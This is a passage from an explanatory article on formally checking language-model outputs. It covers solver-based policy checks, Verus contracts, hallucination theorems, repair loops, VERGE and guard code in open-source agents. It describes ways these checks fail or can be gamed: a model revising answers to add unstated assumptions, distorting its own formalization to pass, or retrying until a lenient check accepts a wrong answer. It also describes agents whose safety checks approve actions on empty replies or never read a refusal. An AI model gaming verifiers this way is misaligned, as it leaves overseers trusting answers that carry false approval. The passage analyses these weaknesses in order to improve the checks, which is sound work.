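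False rules can also let false claims pass. If the company starts appointing part-time managers but nobody updates the rule that managers work full-time, the system can prove that a part-time manager works full-time. AWS warns against a related mistake, writing a rule without a condition. If the policy contains just `eligibleForParentalLeave`, everyone is eligible, so the claim that a part-time employee in her first week may take the leave would be Valid. Any text that describes someone as ineligible would get the verdict Impossible, which might reveal the mistake.

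Finding such faults takes knowledge of both the subject and logic. In AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024), Neha Rungta of AWS said that it takes a lot of work to know whether the rules for a complex system are right, and added, "You don't have the rules of the entire world."

### A fake doctor's note

A specification can only test what its variables express. AWS illustrates this with the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." ARc might find it valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. The policy could, for instance, contain this rule:

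- if hasDoctorsNote, then maySubmitLate

The translation sets `hasDoctorsNote` to true, and the conclusion follows. The formulas are accurate but incomplete, because nothing in them represents the word "fake".

Suppose someone adds the variable `noteIsGenuine` to the policy and changes the rule to "if hasDoctorsNote and noteIsGenuine, then maySubmitLate". The rule no longer applies to a fake note, so it doesn't imply that the student may submit late. The verdict is Satisfiable, because nothing contradicts that conclusion either. To get Invalid, the policy also needs a rule that students may submit late only with a genuine note.

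AWS expects ARc to give a warning by listing "fake doctor's note" among the premises it could not translate, along with the result NoTranslations. But the ranking that determines an answer's overall result leaves out NoTranslations, so a program that reads only the overall result could miss the warning. ARc would give no warning if the student wrote "I have a doctor's note" without mentioning that it was fake.

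Adding a variable for everything a user might mention isn't practical. According to AWS, each variable makes a check take longer. Similar variables also make mistranslation more likely.

### What an answer omits or implies

A check can reveal a missing condition if the claim's truth depends on it. Suppose the employee who asks about parental leave mentions only that she works full-time, and the chatbot replies that she is eligible. The verdict is Satisfiable, because she might have worked there for only six months.

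Once she has given both facts, "Yes, you are eligible" is Valid. Suppose the handbook also requires her to apply eight weeks in advance and the chatbot doesn't mention this. Its answer is true, but she may miss the deadline.

Stricter checks on each claim can't catch omissions, because removing an inconvenient claim doesn't make the others false. Even an empty answer passes. To catch omissions, the specification has to state what the whole answer must contain, such as the deadline in every answer about eligibility. If the question asks for a list, a program can compare the answer with the complete list in the database.

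A true statement can also suggest a false one. At the company with the staff records, the rules require every manager to work full-time, so "Some of our managers work full-time" is true as long as there is at least one manager. But most readers would conclude that other managers work part-time. Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature. A checker could treat it as a separate claim and find that it contradicts the rules, but a person or a language model would first have to work out what readers will infer, which depends on the conversation.

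### Rules that exclude too little

The effect of a missing or weak rule depends on the kind of check. In a consistency check, it lets more wrong claims through. Without the rule about remote staff, six of the eight staff records would pass instead of five. In an entailment check, fewer claims follow from the remaining rules, so the system withholds correct answers. Losing an exception is different because it makes the remaining rule too strong and therefore false. Weak specifications are especially dangerous when a check compares an output directly with a postcondition, because a weak postcondition accepts almost any output.

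*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models write such specifications. It used Verus, a tool that proves with an SMT solver that a Rust program fulfils its contract, made up of a precondition and a postcondition. Five models, working within four generation systems, wrote contracts and proofs for 762 tasks. The study focuses on 7,081 files that Verus accepted.

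In one task, a program returns the shortest list in a collection. The generated contract required the result to have the right length but not to belong to the collection. For a collection of [1, 2] and [3], the contract also permits [9]. The proof was correct, but it did not show that the program returned a list from the collection.

Wang and colleagues applied three further tests to the accepted files:

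- whether the contract is vacuous, because its precondition admits no input or its postcondition permits every output
- whether it gives the right verdict on a set of correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs
- whether Verus can prove that it is equivalent to a reference contract

Only 42.3% passed all three. That figure may understate the contracts' quality, because 55% of the files with a reported problem failed only because Verus could not prove one contract from the other, and a failed proof attempt does not show that the implication is false. About 24% of the files that Verus accepted had firmer evidence against them, usually a specific wrong verdict. Only 104 files, or 1.5%, had a vacuous contract, so most of the faulty contracts excluded something.

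Higher acceptance rates did not reliably mean better contracts. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus system had 77.0% of its files accepted, compared with 73.4% for StarVerus. But only 87.4% of AutoVerus's contracts passed a test meant to catch postconditions that permit every output, compared with 99.6% of StarVerus's.

Testing a contract on examples helps, but it can miss a weak clause. Verus proved that 63.2% of the 4,749 files that passed every available example were equivalent to the reference. Wang and colleagues also weakened 415 postconditions in contracts that had matched their references, and testing on the examples detected 334 of the changes. In another case, they deleted the requirement that a number N be greater than 0, and testing didn't detect the change because every invalid input in the set also broke a remaining requirement.

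To find out whether a rule is missing, a tester needs a case that breaks only that rule. In the staff records, the part-time remote manager breaks both rules, so the check would reject that record even if one rule were missing. The part-time manager who works in the office breaks only the rule about full-time work, so the check would accept that record if that rule were missing.

Even the reference contracts had gaps. Wang and colleagues selected 61 that looked suspicious, and reviewers identified possible defects in 36, most often a missing guarantee. One reference, for a program that finds the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array. All 11 contracts that Verus had accepted for this task did require it, and 10 of them matched the reference after Wang and colleagues repaired it.

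### Which checks catch which errors?

The table compares five kinds of check. The format check tests for a whole number or a yes-or-no value, and the refinement type restricts the values of one field at a time. Rule consistency uses only the rules. Rule entailment also uses facts that the user states, while a source-attested proof accepts only facts that a trusted tool has read. "Withheld" means that the system holds back a claim, true or false, because it can't prove it.

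| Error | Format | Refinement type | Rule consistency | Rule entailment | Source-attested proof | What would have to be added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible value ("40 days") | missed | caught | caught | caught | caught | a range |
| Broken rule (a part-time manager) | missed | missed | caught | caught | caught | a rule that connects the fields |
| Permitted but wrong value ("9 days") | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught | facts that determine the value |
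| False premise from the user | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught | a source for the premise |
| False or stale source | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | a second, independent source |
| False rule | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | review by someone who knows the subject |
| Missing or weak rule | missed | missed | missed | withheld | withheld | the rule, found by testing cases that break it alone |
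| Claim outside the vocabulary | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | new variables and rules, or removal of the unchecked text |
| Omission | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | a requirement for what the answer must contain |
| True but misleading statement | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | a separate check of what the answer implies |

The entries describe typical designs. For example, a schema with a required deadline field would catch that omission because it already includes the addition listed in the last column.

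### What logic cannot decide

Many of these additions require a more expressive language, and the cost of checking rises with expressiveness.

| Language | Example | Can a program always decide entailment? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no fields | remote staff are not managers | yes, but the worst cases probably take exponential time |
| Whole numbers with addition and order | left + taken = 25 | yes, but the worst cases take at least doubly exponential time |
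| Whole numbers with addition and multiplication | total = days × people | no |
| "For every" and "there exists", with arbitrary relations | every team has a member who can approve leave | no |

With yes-or-no fields, a program can list every possible situation, but three fields give 8 situations and 30 give more than a billion. Solvers can usually avoid listing them all, though *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) notes that no fast method works in every case unless the conjecture P ≠ NP is false. For whole numbers with addition (Presburger arithmetic), the worst-case time to decide whether a formula is true is at least 2 to the power 2^(cn), where n is the length of the formula and c is a constant. When cn rises from 5 to 6, this bound grows from about 4 billion to about 18 billion billion.

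A problem is undecidable if no program always stops with the right answer. For the language in the bottom row, a program can search through all possible proofs and will eventually find one if the premises entail the claim. If they don't, the search may never end, and there is no general way to know whether it will.

Practical systems therefore limit the search for a proof. Wang and colleagues gave each proof attempt 20 seconds at first and repeated unfinished ones with more time. AWS says ARc may time out or return TooComplex when a policy involves exponents or irrational numbers. If a system withholds every claim it hasn't proved, such limits lower its recall but cause no false acceptances. A proof kernel avoids the search by checking a finished proof, though a person or another program still has to find that proof.

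### Must every model hallucinate?

Xu and colleagues concluded more broadly from this branch of mathematics that no language model can be free of hallucination. They define a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates in that world if, however much it is trained, it still answers at least one question incorrectly.

Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. It starts with a numbered list of all the models and another of all the questions. The table shows the first few of each, with invented answers.

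| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer, by definition | no | no | yes |

The correct answer to question 0 is defined as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If there are infinitely many possible answers, as when an answer can be any text, the correct answer to question n can differ from the answers of models 0 through n. Model 20 is then wrong on question 20 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

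The proof is valid, but its "correct answers" are chosen only to contradict the models' answers. It shows that for any list of models there is a conceivable world in which they all fail, but not that they fail in the actual world, on questions about leave or chemistry. Xu and colleagues reply that the formal world is part of the real one, but this doesn't make the constructed answers true of anything real.

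No program can correctly answer every question of certain kinds, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will eventually stop. Imamura (2026) points out in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that a system that must reply "yes" or "no" to every question of this kind will get some wrong. This follows from results that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

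A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, with enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the inputs are, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. Suppose users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on question 20 and every later question then makes an error less than once in a million questions. The result doesn't guarantee that any actual model has enough data to reach such a low rate.

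For a system with runtime checks, the most important gap in the theorem is its treatment of abstention. Xu and colleagues count every departure from the one correct answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" usually counts as one even though it asserts nothing false about the subject. They acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for individual models does not apply to models with external knowledge.

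Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers some questions without hallucinating. It looks up the chemical symbol for gold in a database of questions and answers, computes 3 + 8 with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything it can't handle. Xu and colleagues argue that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. For the calculator, that would be a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11. The database must be correct. Even then, a finite database would not be enough if the system had to answer every question, because the diagonal argument could still apply to questions the database doesn't cover.

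Imamura describes a limit on checkers that may abstain. In a formal theory of whole numbers with addition and multiplication, some sentences have a proof, some have a refutation, and some have neither. No program that always stops can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the rest. A program could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time, but it would search forever on a sentence with neither. If it stops searching at some point so that it can abstain, it will also abstain on some sentences that it could have settled with more time.

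This limit doesn't apply to decidable theories, such as Presburger arithmetic. For each of these, some program can correctly answer every question that the theory settles, although Imamura notes that this doesn't show whether a deployed language model will do so. The staff rules and the leave equation both fall within decidable theories. Undecidability probably contributed little to ARc's low recall, since its rules are simple and policies seldom need difficult arithmetic.

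## What should happen when a check fails?

A checker's designers have to decide what the system does after a failed check. Suppose the leave assistant writes "You are entitled to 25 days a year and have 9 days left", and the solver finds that the only remaining balance consistent with the records is 12 days. The system can respond in four main ways.

| Response | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
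| Block | the program stops, so nobody can book nine days on the strength of the answer | a correct answer that fails the check also stops the work |
| Abstain | the user reads "I can't confirm how many days you have left", or a member of staff takes over | staff have to deal with many questions |
| Return the part that passes | the user reads only "You are entitled to 25 days a year" | the remaining text may mislead |
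| Repair | the model receives the error and writes a new answer for the system to check | a new wrong answer may pass |

Designers can combine these, for example by allowing three repairs before the system abstains.

### Blocking and abstaining

Blocking suits answers that another program will act on, while abstaining suits a conversation, which can continue without the answer. An answer that fails a check may still be right. In An and colleagues' main test, 64% of the answers that ARc withheld were correct, so a message that the answer was wrong would usually have been false. The system should report only that it could not confirm the claim, unless the solver has refuted it.

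An and colleagues defend ARc's low recall by arguing that a withheld answer can go back to the model for revision or on to a support agent. Without revision, even a chatbot that was always right would send about 85% of its answers to staff at ARc's recall in that test. Revision is attractive because it might reduce that number.

### Retrying under a contract

*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of automatic repair. DSPy is a framework for writing programs that call language models several times. The programmer attaches a condition to a call, such as a limit of 100 characters on a search query. If the output fails the condition, the program calls the model again with the failed output and an error message in the prompt. If the output still fails after the last retry, a condition marked `Assert` halts the program, while one marked `Suggest` logs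 a warning and lets the program continue.

In tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, retries worked best on format. The share of quizzes in valid JSON rose from 37.6% to 98.8%. On questions that needed several searches, the share of conditions met rose from 66.2% to 88.0%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 41.6% to 43.0%. In tweet writing, the share of tweets without hashtags rose from 19.8% to 67.6%, while the share faithful to the source fell from 79.0% to 70.4%. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that some conditions conflicted, so a revision to meet one could violate another. The system therefore has to repeat every check after a revision, including those the earlier answer passed.

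Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, puts a contract around each call to a model. "DbC" stands for Meyer's design by contract. The programmer defines types for the input and output and writes the conditions. The layer then works in six steps:

1. It checks the type of the input.
2. It tests the preconditions. If one fails, a language model may correct the input.
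3. It runs an intermediate step, if the programmer has written one.
4. The model generates an output of the required type.
5. It tests the postconditions. If one fails, the model tries again, up to a set limit, with the earlier error messages in its prompt.
6. The programmer's own code runs, whether or not the contract succeeded. After a failure it can return the unverified output or a safe default.

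Repairing an input is riskier than repairing an output. Meyer treated a failed precondition as an error in the calling code, but this layer can fill a missing field with a value extracted from the text or a default. If the leave assistant doesn't know how many days the employee has taken and the model fills in 16, the answer "9 days" satisfies the equation even though the 16 may be wrong. Designers can prevent this by accepting only attested facts in such fields.

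When every condition passes, the output is guaranteed to have the right type and satisfy the programmer's conditions. This guarantee doesn't cover the fallback, which is meant to keep the system running after a contract fails. Any program that uses the result has to check whether the contract succeeded, or it may treat an unverified answer as verified.

Leoveanu-Condrei also calls two systems functionally equivalent with respect to a contract if both satisfy it. This equivalence can be weak. If the contract requires only a whole number from 0 to 25, an assistant that answers 12 is equivalent to one that answers 9.

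Leoveanu-Condrei estimates how often a model satisfies its contract as the share of repeated runs in which all conditions pass. To simplify the calculation, he multiplies the pass rates of groups of conditions as if the groups were independent. For two groups that each pass 90% of the time, this gives 81%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. The paper includes no measured rates, and a Lean proof that the layer itself works correctly is planned for future work.

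### The cost of retrying

Each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. A hypothetical check that accepts 50% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones would be useful, since it is 25 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers to easy questions, which the model gets right 60% of the time, and to hard ones, which it gets right 1% of the time.

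| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 300 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | about 20 |
| Answers withheld | 692 | about 975 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 2.6% | 80% |

The general rule is

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds before the check × (acceptance rate for right answers ÷ acceptance rate for wrong answers)

For easy questions, the odds of a right answer before the check are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and multiplying by 25 gives 37.5 right answers for each wrong one. For hard questions, the odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 25 gives about one right answer for every four wrong ones.

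When the system makes only one attempt at a hard question, it withholds almost every answer, so the user seldom sees a wrong one. Retrying after a failed check removes this protection.

| Attempts allowed on a hard question | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 17.7% | 77.8% |
| 100 | 18.5% | 73.4% | 8.1% |
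| No limit | 20.2% | 79.8% | 0% |

If the system retries until something passes, about 80% of hard questions end in a wrong answer that carries the check's approval.

Unlimited retries also raise the overall error rate. Suppose one question in ten is hard and the rest are easy. With one attempt per question, 3.3% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 10.3% when attempts are unlimited. Answers to easy questions tend to pass early, so later attempts go increasingly to hard ones. Among answers accepted on the eleventh attempt, 19% are wrong. Limiting retries prevents many of these late errors.

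*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same problem when a model keeps generating programs until one passes a set of tests. If the tests sometimes accept wrong programs, resampling can't lower the probability that an accepted program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing power is available. On the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, the best number of attempts was often below 10 when accepting a wrong program carried a penalty.

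The calculation assumes that each new answer has the same chance of being right, and each wrong answer the same 2% chance of passing, regardless of earlier attempts. If a model instead keeps repeating one wrong answer that the check always rejects, further attempts won't produce a right answer, but they won't let a wrong one through either.

Feedback is meant to break the assumption, because the model changes its answer in response to the error, which can make the next answer more likely to be right. If feedback raised the model's accuracy on hard questions from 1% to 20%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall from 80% to 14%. But feedback can also teach the model what the check accepts, and a model that writes its own formalization might distort it to pass. If feedback raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 2% to 20%, the share of wrong answers among those accepted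 on easy questions would rise from 2.6% to 21%. In both cases the check accepts more answers, so a higher acceptance rate alone does not show that the answers have improved.

### Does the solver's feedback improve answers?

An and colleagues tested repair with ARc on policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the formal rules. A language model used ARc's feedback to revise each answer that ARc had not accepted. After three rounds, the share of answers with the verdict Valid rose from 9% to 46%, and the success of a repair depended on the answer's original verdict.

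| Original verdict | Became Valid within five rounds |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

Feedback helped most when the solver returned a definite result about the answer. For translation problems, An and colleagues found that revising the policy model was more effective, for example by adding a missing variable. An Impossible verdict concerns the premises, so changing the conclusion cannot resolve it.

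For a Satisfiable answer, the feedback shows what the answer depends on, such as the 15 credits in the park example. A good revision would be "Yes, if you buy 15 credits." But "Yes, because you have bought 15 credits" could also be Valid, even though she never said she had bought any. ARc accepts premises without checking them, so the model can get an answer to pass by adding assumptions. The success rates don't distinguish between these two kinds of revision.

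A second experiment compared ARc with language-model judges on ConditionalQA-logic, with rules that nobody had vetted. Each checker gave feedback on the answers it rejected and then checked the revisions, for up to ten rounds. According to human annotators, the source documents don't answer 14 of the questions.

| Checker | Accepted at first | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Unanswerable questions with an accepted answer |
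|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |
| Three judges | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| One judge | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |

The single judge eventually accepted an answer to all 14 unanswerable questions, which is the failure the retry calculation predicts for a lenient check. ARc did much better on these questions, but it also accepted few answers of any kind.

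The experiment doesn't show how many of the other newly accepted answers were right. An and colleagues had the three judges assess ARc's final answers, and going by the published figures, the judges rejected about 43% of those ARc had accepted. The judges also make mistakes, so the 43% isn't ARc's error rate, but the disagreement is a reason not to read the rise from 9% to 46% as an equal rise in accuracy.

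### Locating the error

*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more precise feedback leads to better repairs. The system, developed at AWS, splits an answer into separate claims. It sends mathematical, logical and temporal claims to an SMT solver, and sends vague claims and claims about common sense or probability to a panel of language-model judges. When claims conflict, it computes a minimal correction subset, which is a set of claims whose removal makes the rest consistent, though removing only some of them would not.

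Suppose a team's rule is that only one person may be away on any day, and the model proposes this schedule:

- Ana is away on Monday.
- Ben is away on Monday.
- Carla is away on Tuesday.

Each claim is consistent with the rule by itself, but the claims about Ana and Ben conflict, and removing either one resolves the conflict. VERGE goes through the claims in order of confidence and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. If the claim about Ana has higher confidence, VERGE keeps it and sends the claim about Ben back to the model for revision. For 20 claims, this takes 20 solver calls, whereas testing every subset would take over a million. The method can remove more claims than necessary. It also can't determine which claim is false, so if Ben actually has the approved leave, the model will be prompted to change the correct claim.

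Singh and colleagues compared VERGE with a single attempt and with self-refinement, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. VERGE and self-refinement each had up to three rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the open model GPT-OSS-120B with each method, and with a version of VERGE in which judges checked every claim.

| Test | One attempt | Self-refinement | VERGE, judges only | VERGE |
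|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic) | 32.0 | 42.9 | 80.8 | 84.7 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.4 | 67.2 | 75.8 | 89.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 84.0 | 72.2 | 70.2 | 91.0 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission) | 87.8 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 91.7 |
| BBEH (mixed reasoning) | 38.4 | 37.4 | 41.7 | 58.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.2 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 30.5 |

Adding the solver improved results on every test, by 3.9 to 20.8 points over judges alone. More detailed feedback also helped. Averaged over the six tests, accuracy was 63.0% when the feedback included only the fact that there was a contradiction, about 67% when it also included which statements conflicted, and about 74% with the full system. In a longer, ten-round run, VERGE's accuracy rose on all six tests, while self-refinement usually made answers worse.

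Some of the gains have another cause. On FOLIO, the judges-only version achieved most of the improvement, and the single-attempt score of 32.0% is about what random guessing among "true", "false" and "uncertain" would give. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrote valid solver code only about 30% of the time, yet VERGE raised its FOLIO score from 40.4% to 89.2%. The judges ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored much higher on FOLIO by itself than either GPT-OSS model, so their feedback may account for part of the improvement.

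VERGE's approval is also weaker than a proof. A claim scores 1.0 if the context entails it, 0.9 if the judges support it, 0.7 if it is merely consistent with the context, and 0 if it contradicts the context. The system averages the scores, subtracts a penalty if they vary, and accepts the answer if the result is at least 0.75 and the claims are consistent with each other. An answer with three entailed claims and one merely consistent claim scores about 0.8, so it passes with an unproved claim. If no answer reaches 0.75, VERGE returns the one with the highest score instead of abstaining. Singh and colleagues warn of "verified hallucinations", which occur when the solver approves a formula that misrepresents the claim.

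*VeryTrace* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning traces. It combines fixed checks with language-model audits, reports where each error occurred, and lets the model repair the trace. It outperformed strong prompting methods in tests of mathematics, planning and family relationships.

### Keeping the part that passes

If one claim in ten fails, withholding the other nine wastes useful information. Koomullil's Maximal Certifiable Residue is a rule for deciding which claims to keep. Each claim has a weight for its importance, and the designer sets constraints, such as that the evidence must support every claim and no two claims may contradict each other. The system releases the set of claims with the greatest total weight that satisfies the constraints, and logs the remaining claims. If only the empty set qualifies, it abstains.

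Finding the best set of claims can be very slow, because the number of possible sets doubles with each added claim. If every constraint concerns a single claim, the system can just remove the claims that fail. In harder cases, an ordinary solver searches for the best set, and Lean checks the result.

In Koomullil's medical example, the evidence supported the recommended drug but contradicted the claim that the patient had no allergy to it. Keeping every supported claim would mean recommending the drug to a patient who may be allergic. To prevent this, Koomullil adds a constraint that the system may recommend the drug only if the evidence supports the no-allergy claim. The residue is then the diagnosis (weight 3) and how often to take the drug (weight 1).

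This blocks the dangerous recommendation but leaves the patient with instructions on how often to take an unnamed drug. The evidence supports both remaining claims. The problem arises because the weights and support scores don't represent the connection between the frequency and the missing drug.

The designer could fix this by treating the drug and its frequency as one claim, which the system keeps or drops as a whole. In this example, only the diagnosis would remain. A constraint that keeps the frequency only if the drug also stays would not meet the requirement of Koomullil's certificate that removing claims never breaks a constraint. Removing the drug while keeping the frequency would break this one.

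Dropping claims can also remove a condition the reader needs, such as the deadline for applying for parental leave. If two well-supported claims contradict each other, the rule keeps the one with the greater weight, even if that claim is false.

Koomullil requires a test that the full list of claims can be reassembled into the original answer, so that a model can't leave out a problematic claim when it splits the text. That test can't check the shortened answer, which is meant to differ from the original. A system could check the shortened answer as a new one and specify what it must contain. It should also tell the reader what it removed. In the medical example, the log records the conflict about allergies, but the patient sees only the answer.

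## How are these checks used in working systems?

Most of the checkers described so far are research prototypes that their designers tested on prepared questions. Software in everyday use mostly relies on simpler checks, which programmers write separately for each place a program calls a language model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines these checks in 40 popular open-source agents, which are programs that let a model choose actions such as editing a file or running a command.

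### Contracts around each call

The agents include Codex and Gemini CLI, which write software, and others that browse the web, do research or analyse investments. Each has more than 5,000 stars, a measure of popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Weng and colleagues left out chatbots and question-answering systems that only produce text, so their results mostly concern outputs that software acts on. Of the 917 model outputs they traced, 71% went only to the program or to other models, without a person seeing them first.

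Weng and colleagues inspected 1,226 places where an automatic search found that a program might call a model, and counted 496 distinct calls. They treat each call as a Hoare triple. Preconditions restrict when the program makes the call and with what input, further constraints shape the request, and postconditions restrict which replies the program accepts. The model doesn't guarantee any postcondition, so a postcondition holds only where the program checks the reply.

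Each constraint has one of three levels of assurance.

| Level | How the program enforces the constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | it asks the model to comply and never checks | TradingAgents asks for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but checks only that the reply contains a tool call |
| Code-checked | it tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one | UFO tests whether the reply has the required fields and types |
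| Capability-bound | it gives the model no means of violating the constraint | TradingAgents gives one of its analysts access to only four tools |

The leave assistant's 25-day limit would be prompt-only if the model were just instructed never to state more. It would be code-checked if a program rejected "40 days", and capability-bound if the program filled in the number itself, so that the model had no way to exceed the limit.

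Reading a program shows which checks it contains, but not which ones are missing. Weng and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.6 Sol four separate tasks, each with different material:

1. Read the code and describe what the call has to achieve, without mentioning how the code does it.
2. From this description alone, derive the expected contract. A constraint belongs in it only if some failure could occur without it.
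3. From the code alone, list the constraints that the program implements.
4. Compare the two contracts.

Three of the paper's authors reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgments, and usually agreed with each other. Even so, the expected contracts represent one group's view of what each call needs. The table shows the results for the 2,699 expected constraints.

| Result | Share of expected constraints |
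|---|---|
| Satisfied | 37% |
| Covered only for some values, conditions or paths | 39% |
| Missing | 15% |
| Contradicted, because the program permits what the constraint forbids | 5% |
| Enforced too late or at too weak a level | 4% |

Although 82% of the calls had code checks both before and after them, only 5.3% satisfied their whole contract. That result is less bad than it sounds, because a call fails if even one constraint is only partly covered. A typical contract had four constraints, so if programs satisfied each one independently 37% of the time, only about 2% of contracts would pass. The results for individual constraints are more informative.

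Programs used code checks or limits on the model's capabilities to enforce 78% of the constraints they implemented, and left the other 22% to the prompt. They left 67% of the constraints in the request itself to the prompt alone, but code cannot check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully. Weng and colleagues classified only 43 of the 1,697 unmet constraints as cases where code should have checked something that the prompt only requested, and incomplete checks were much more common.

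### Is it the format or the content that programs check?

Weng and colleagues divide the implemented constraints into syntactic ones, which concern form, and semantic ones, which concern meaning, but don't count factual constraints separately. Programs relied on the prompt alone for 13% of the syntactic constraints and 28% of the semantic ones. The 13% amounts to 268 constraints, such as limits on the length of a list, that an ordinary program could have checked. The semantic group covers much more than factual accuracy, including whether the model chose one of the available actions.

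Among the unmet constraints, the category closest to factual accuracy is "unchecked content", with 253 cases in 34 systems. In these cases, the reply should have been based on the material, but the program accepted it without checking. The category also includes simpler faults, such as a program called AgenticSeek keeping empty summaries. Incomplete format checks were about as common, with 249 cases in 32 systems.

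The constraints that programs apply after a call to a language model mostly serve to keep the program running. Weng and colleagues found 557 constraints that extract or tidy the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that compare a value with a permitted list or range.

The study also tested whether gaps caused harm in practice, and triggered 38 faults. Small code changes stopped the original exploit in every case and blocked 23 of the faults completely. Some of the others required judging meaning, which pattern matching can't do. The tests focused on security and excluded gaps that only caused a failed run or a lower-quality result. A false sentence in a report would usually be excluded, so the study does not measure how often weak contracts let false claims through.

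Some programs ran a check and then misused its result. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lower-case "no" counts as approval. An optional safety check in Gemini CLI allows an action if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, the policy check refused a click in every test, but the code that clicked never read the decision.

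### Buying a checker from Amazon

The same mistakes could defeat Amazon's ARc, which tests answers against a formalized policy. According to the AWS user guide, ARc returns findings but does not block anything. The customer's program has to read the verdict and decide whether to show the answer, revise it or ask the user a question. A program that treated a missing verdict as approval would repeat the fault in Gemini CLI.

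In June 2026 the guide also listed these limits:

- ARc checks only complete responses, so a chatbot can't verify text while it is still streaming to the user.
- It supports only US English.
- It gives no protection against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions or other manipulated text in a model's input. ARc checks whatever text it receives, and AWS recommends a separate filter.
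- It ignores text unrelated to the policy and can't detect that an answer is off topic.
- Each additional variable in the policy makes checks slower.
- A source document may have at most 50,000 characters, so customers have to split longer ones and merge the resulting rules.

AWS charges for every check, whatever the verdict. If an answer is repaired three times, the customer pays for four checks, even if the system abstains in the end.

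Later that month, AWS made the service available in Sydney and added a procedure that rewrites the descriptions and types of variables to reduce ambiguous translations. Neither announcement mentions changes to the limits above.

The advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses is easy to mistake for recall, which was 14.9% in An and colleagues' main test. The only measure near 99% was what they call "soundness", the share of all decisions that are not false acceptances. According to the user guide, the "provable assurance" promised in the 2025 announcement depends on how well language models translate the text into logic and on whether the policy has variables for details such as a fake doctor's note.

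### Checks over a whole conversation

A checker that tests each answer separately may miss contradictions between them. Suppose an assistant tells an employee on Monday that she may carry over leave and on Wednesday that she may not. If the rules don't settle the question, a consistency check would accept both answers. An entailment check couldn't accept both if it used the same consistent premises each time. It could if the premises changed between the questions, for example because she first described herself as full-time and later as part-time.

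TemporalGuard, which Cohen and colleagues presented in 2026, checks a conversation as a sequence of messages. According to *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), it treats the conversation as the record of a running program, turns the messages into basic propositions, and tests them against safety policies written in past-time temporal logic. A formula in this logic refers only to the present and earlier moments, so a monitor can decide whether a new message breaks a policy without waiting for later messages.

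An invented rule for the leave assistant uses three propositions:

- promised: the message states that the employee may carry over leave
- denied: the message states that she may not
- withdrawn: the message takes back an earlier statement that she may

The rule is

denied → ¬(¬withdrawn S promised)

where S means "since". The part in brackets is true if the assistant has made the promise and has not withdrawn it since. The rule forbids a denial while such a promise stands.

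The monitor doesn't have to reread the conversation. It stores one yes-or-no value, whether a promise stands, and updates it after each message:

stands now = promised now, or (stood before and not withdrawn now)

| Day | Content of the message | Does a promise stand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | she may carry over leave | yes | passes |
| Tuesday | her manager has to approve her leave | yes | passes |
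| Wednesday | she may not carry over leave | yes | fails |

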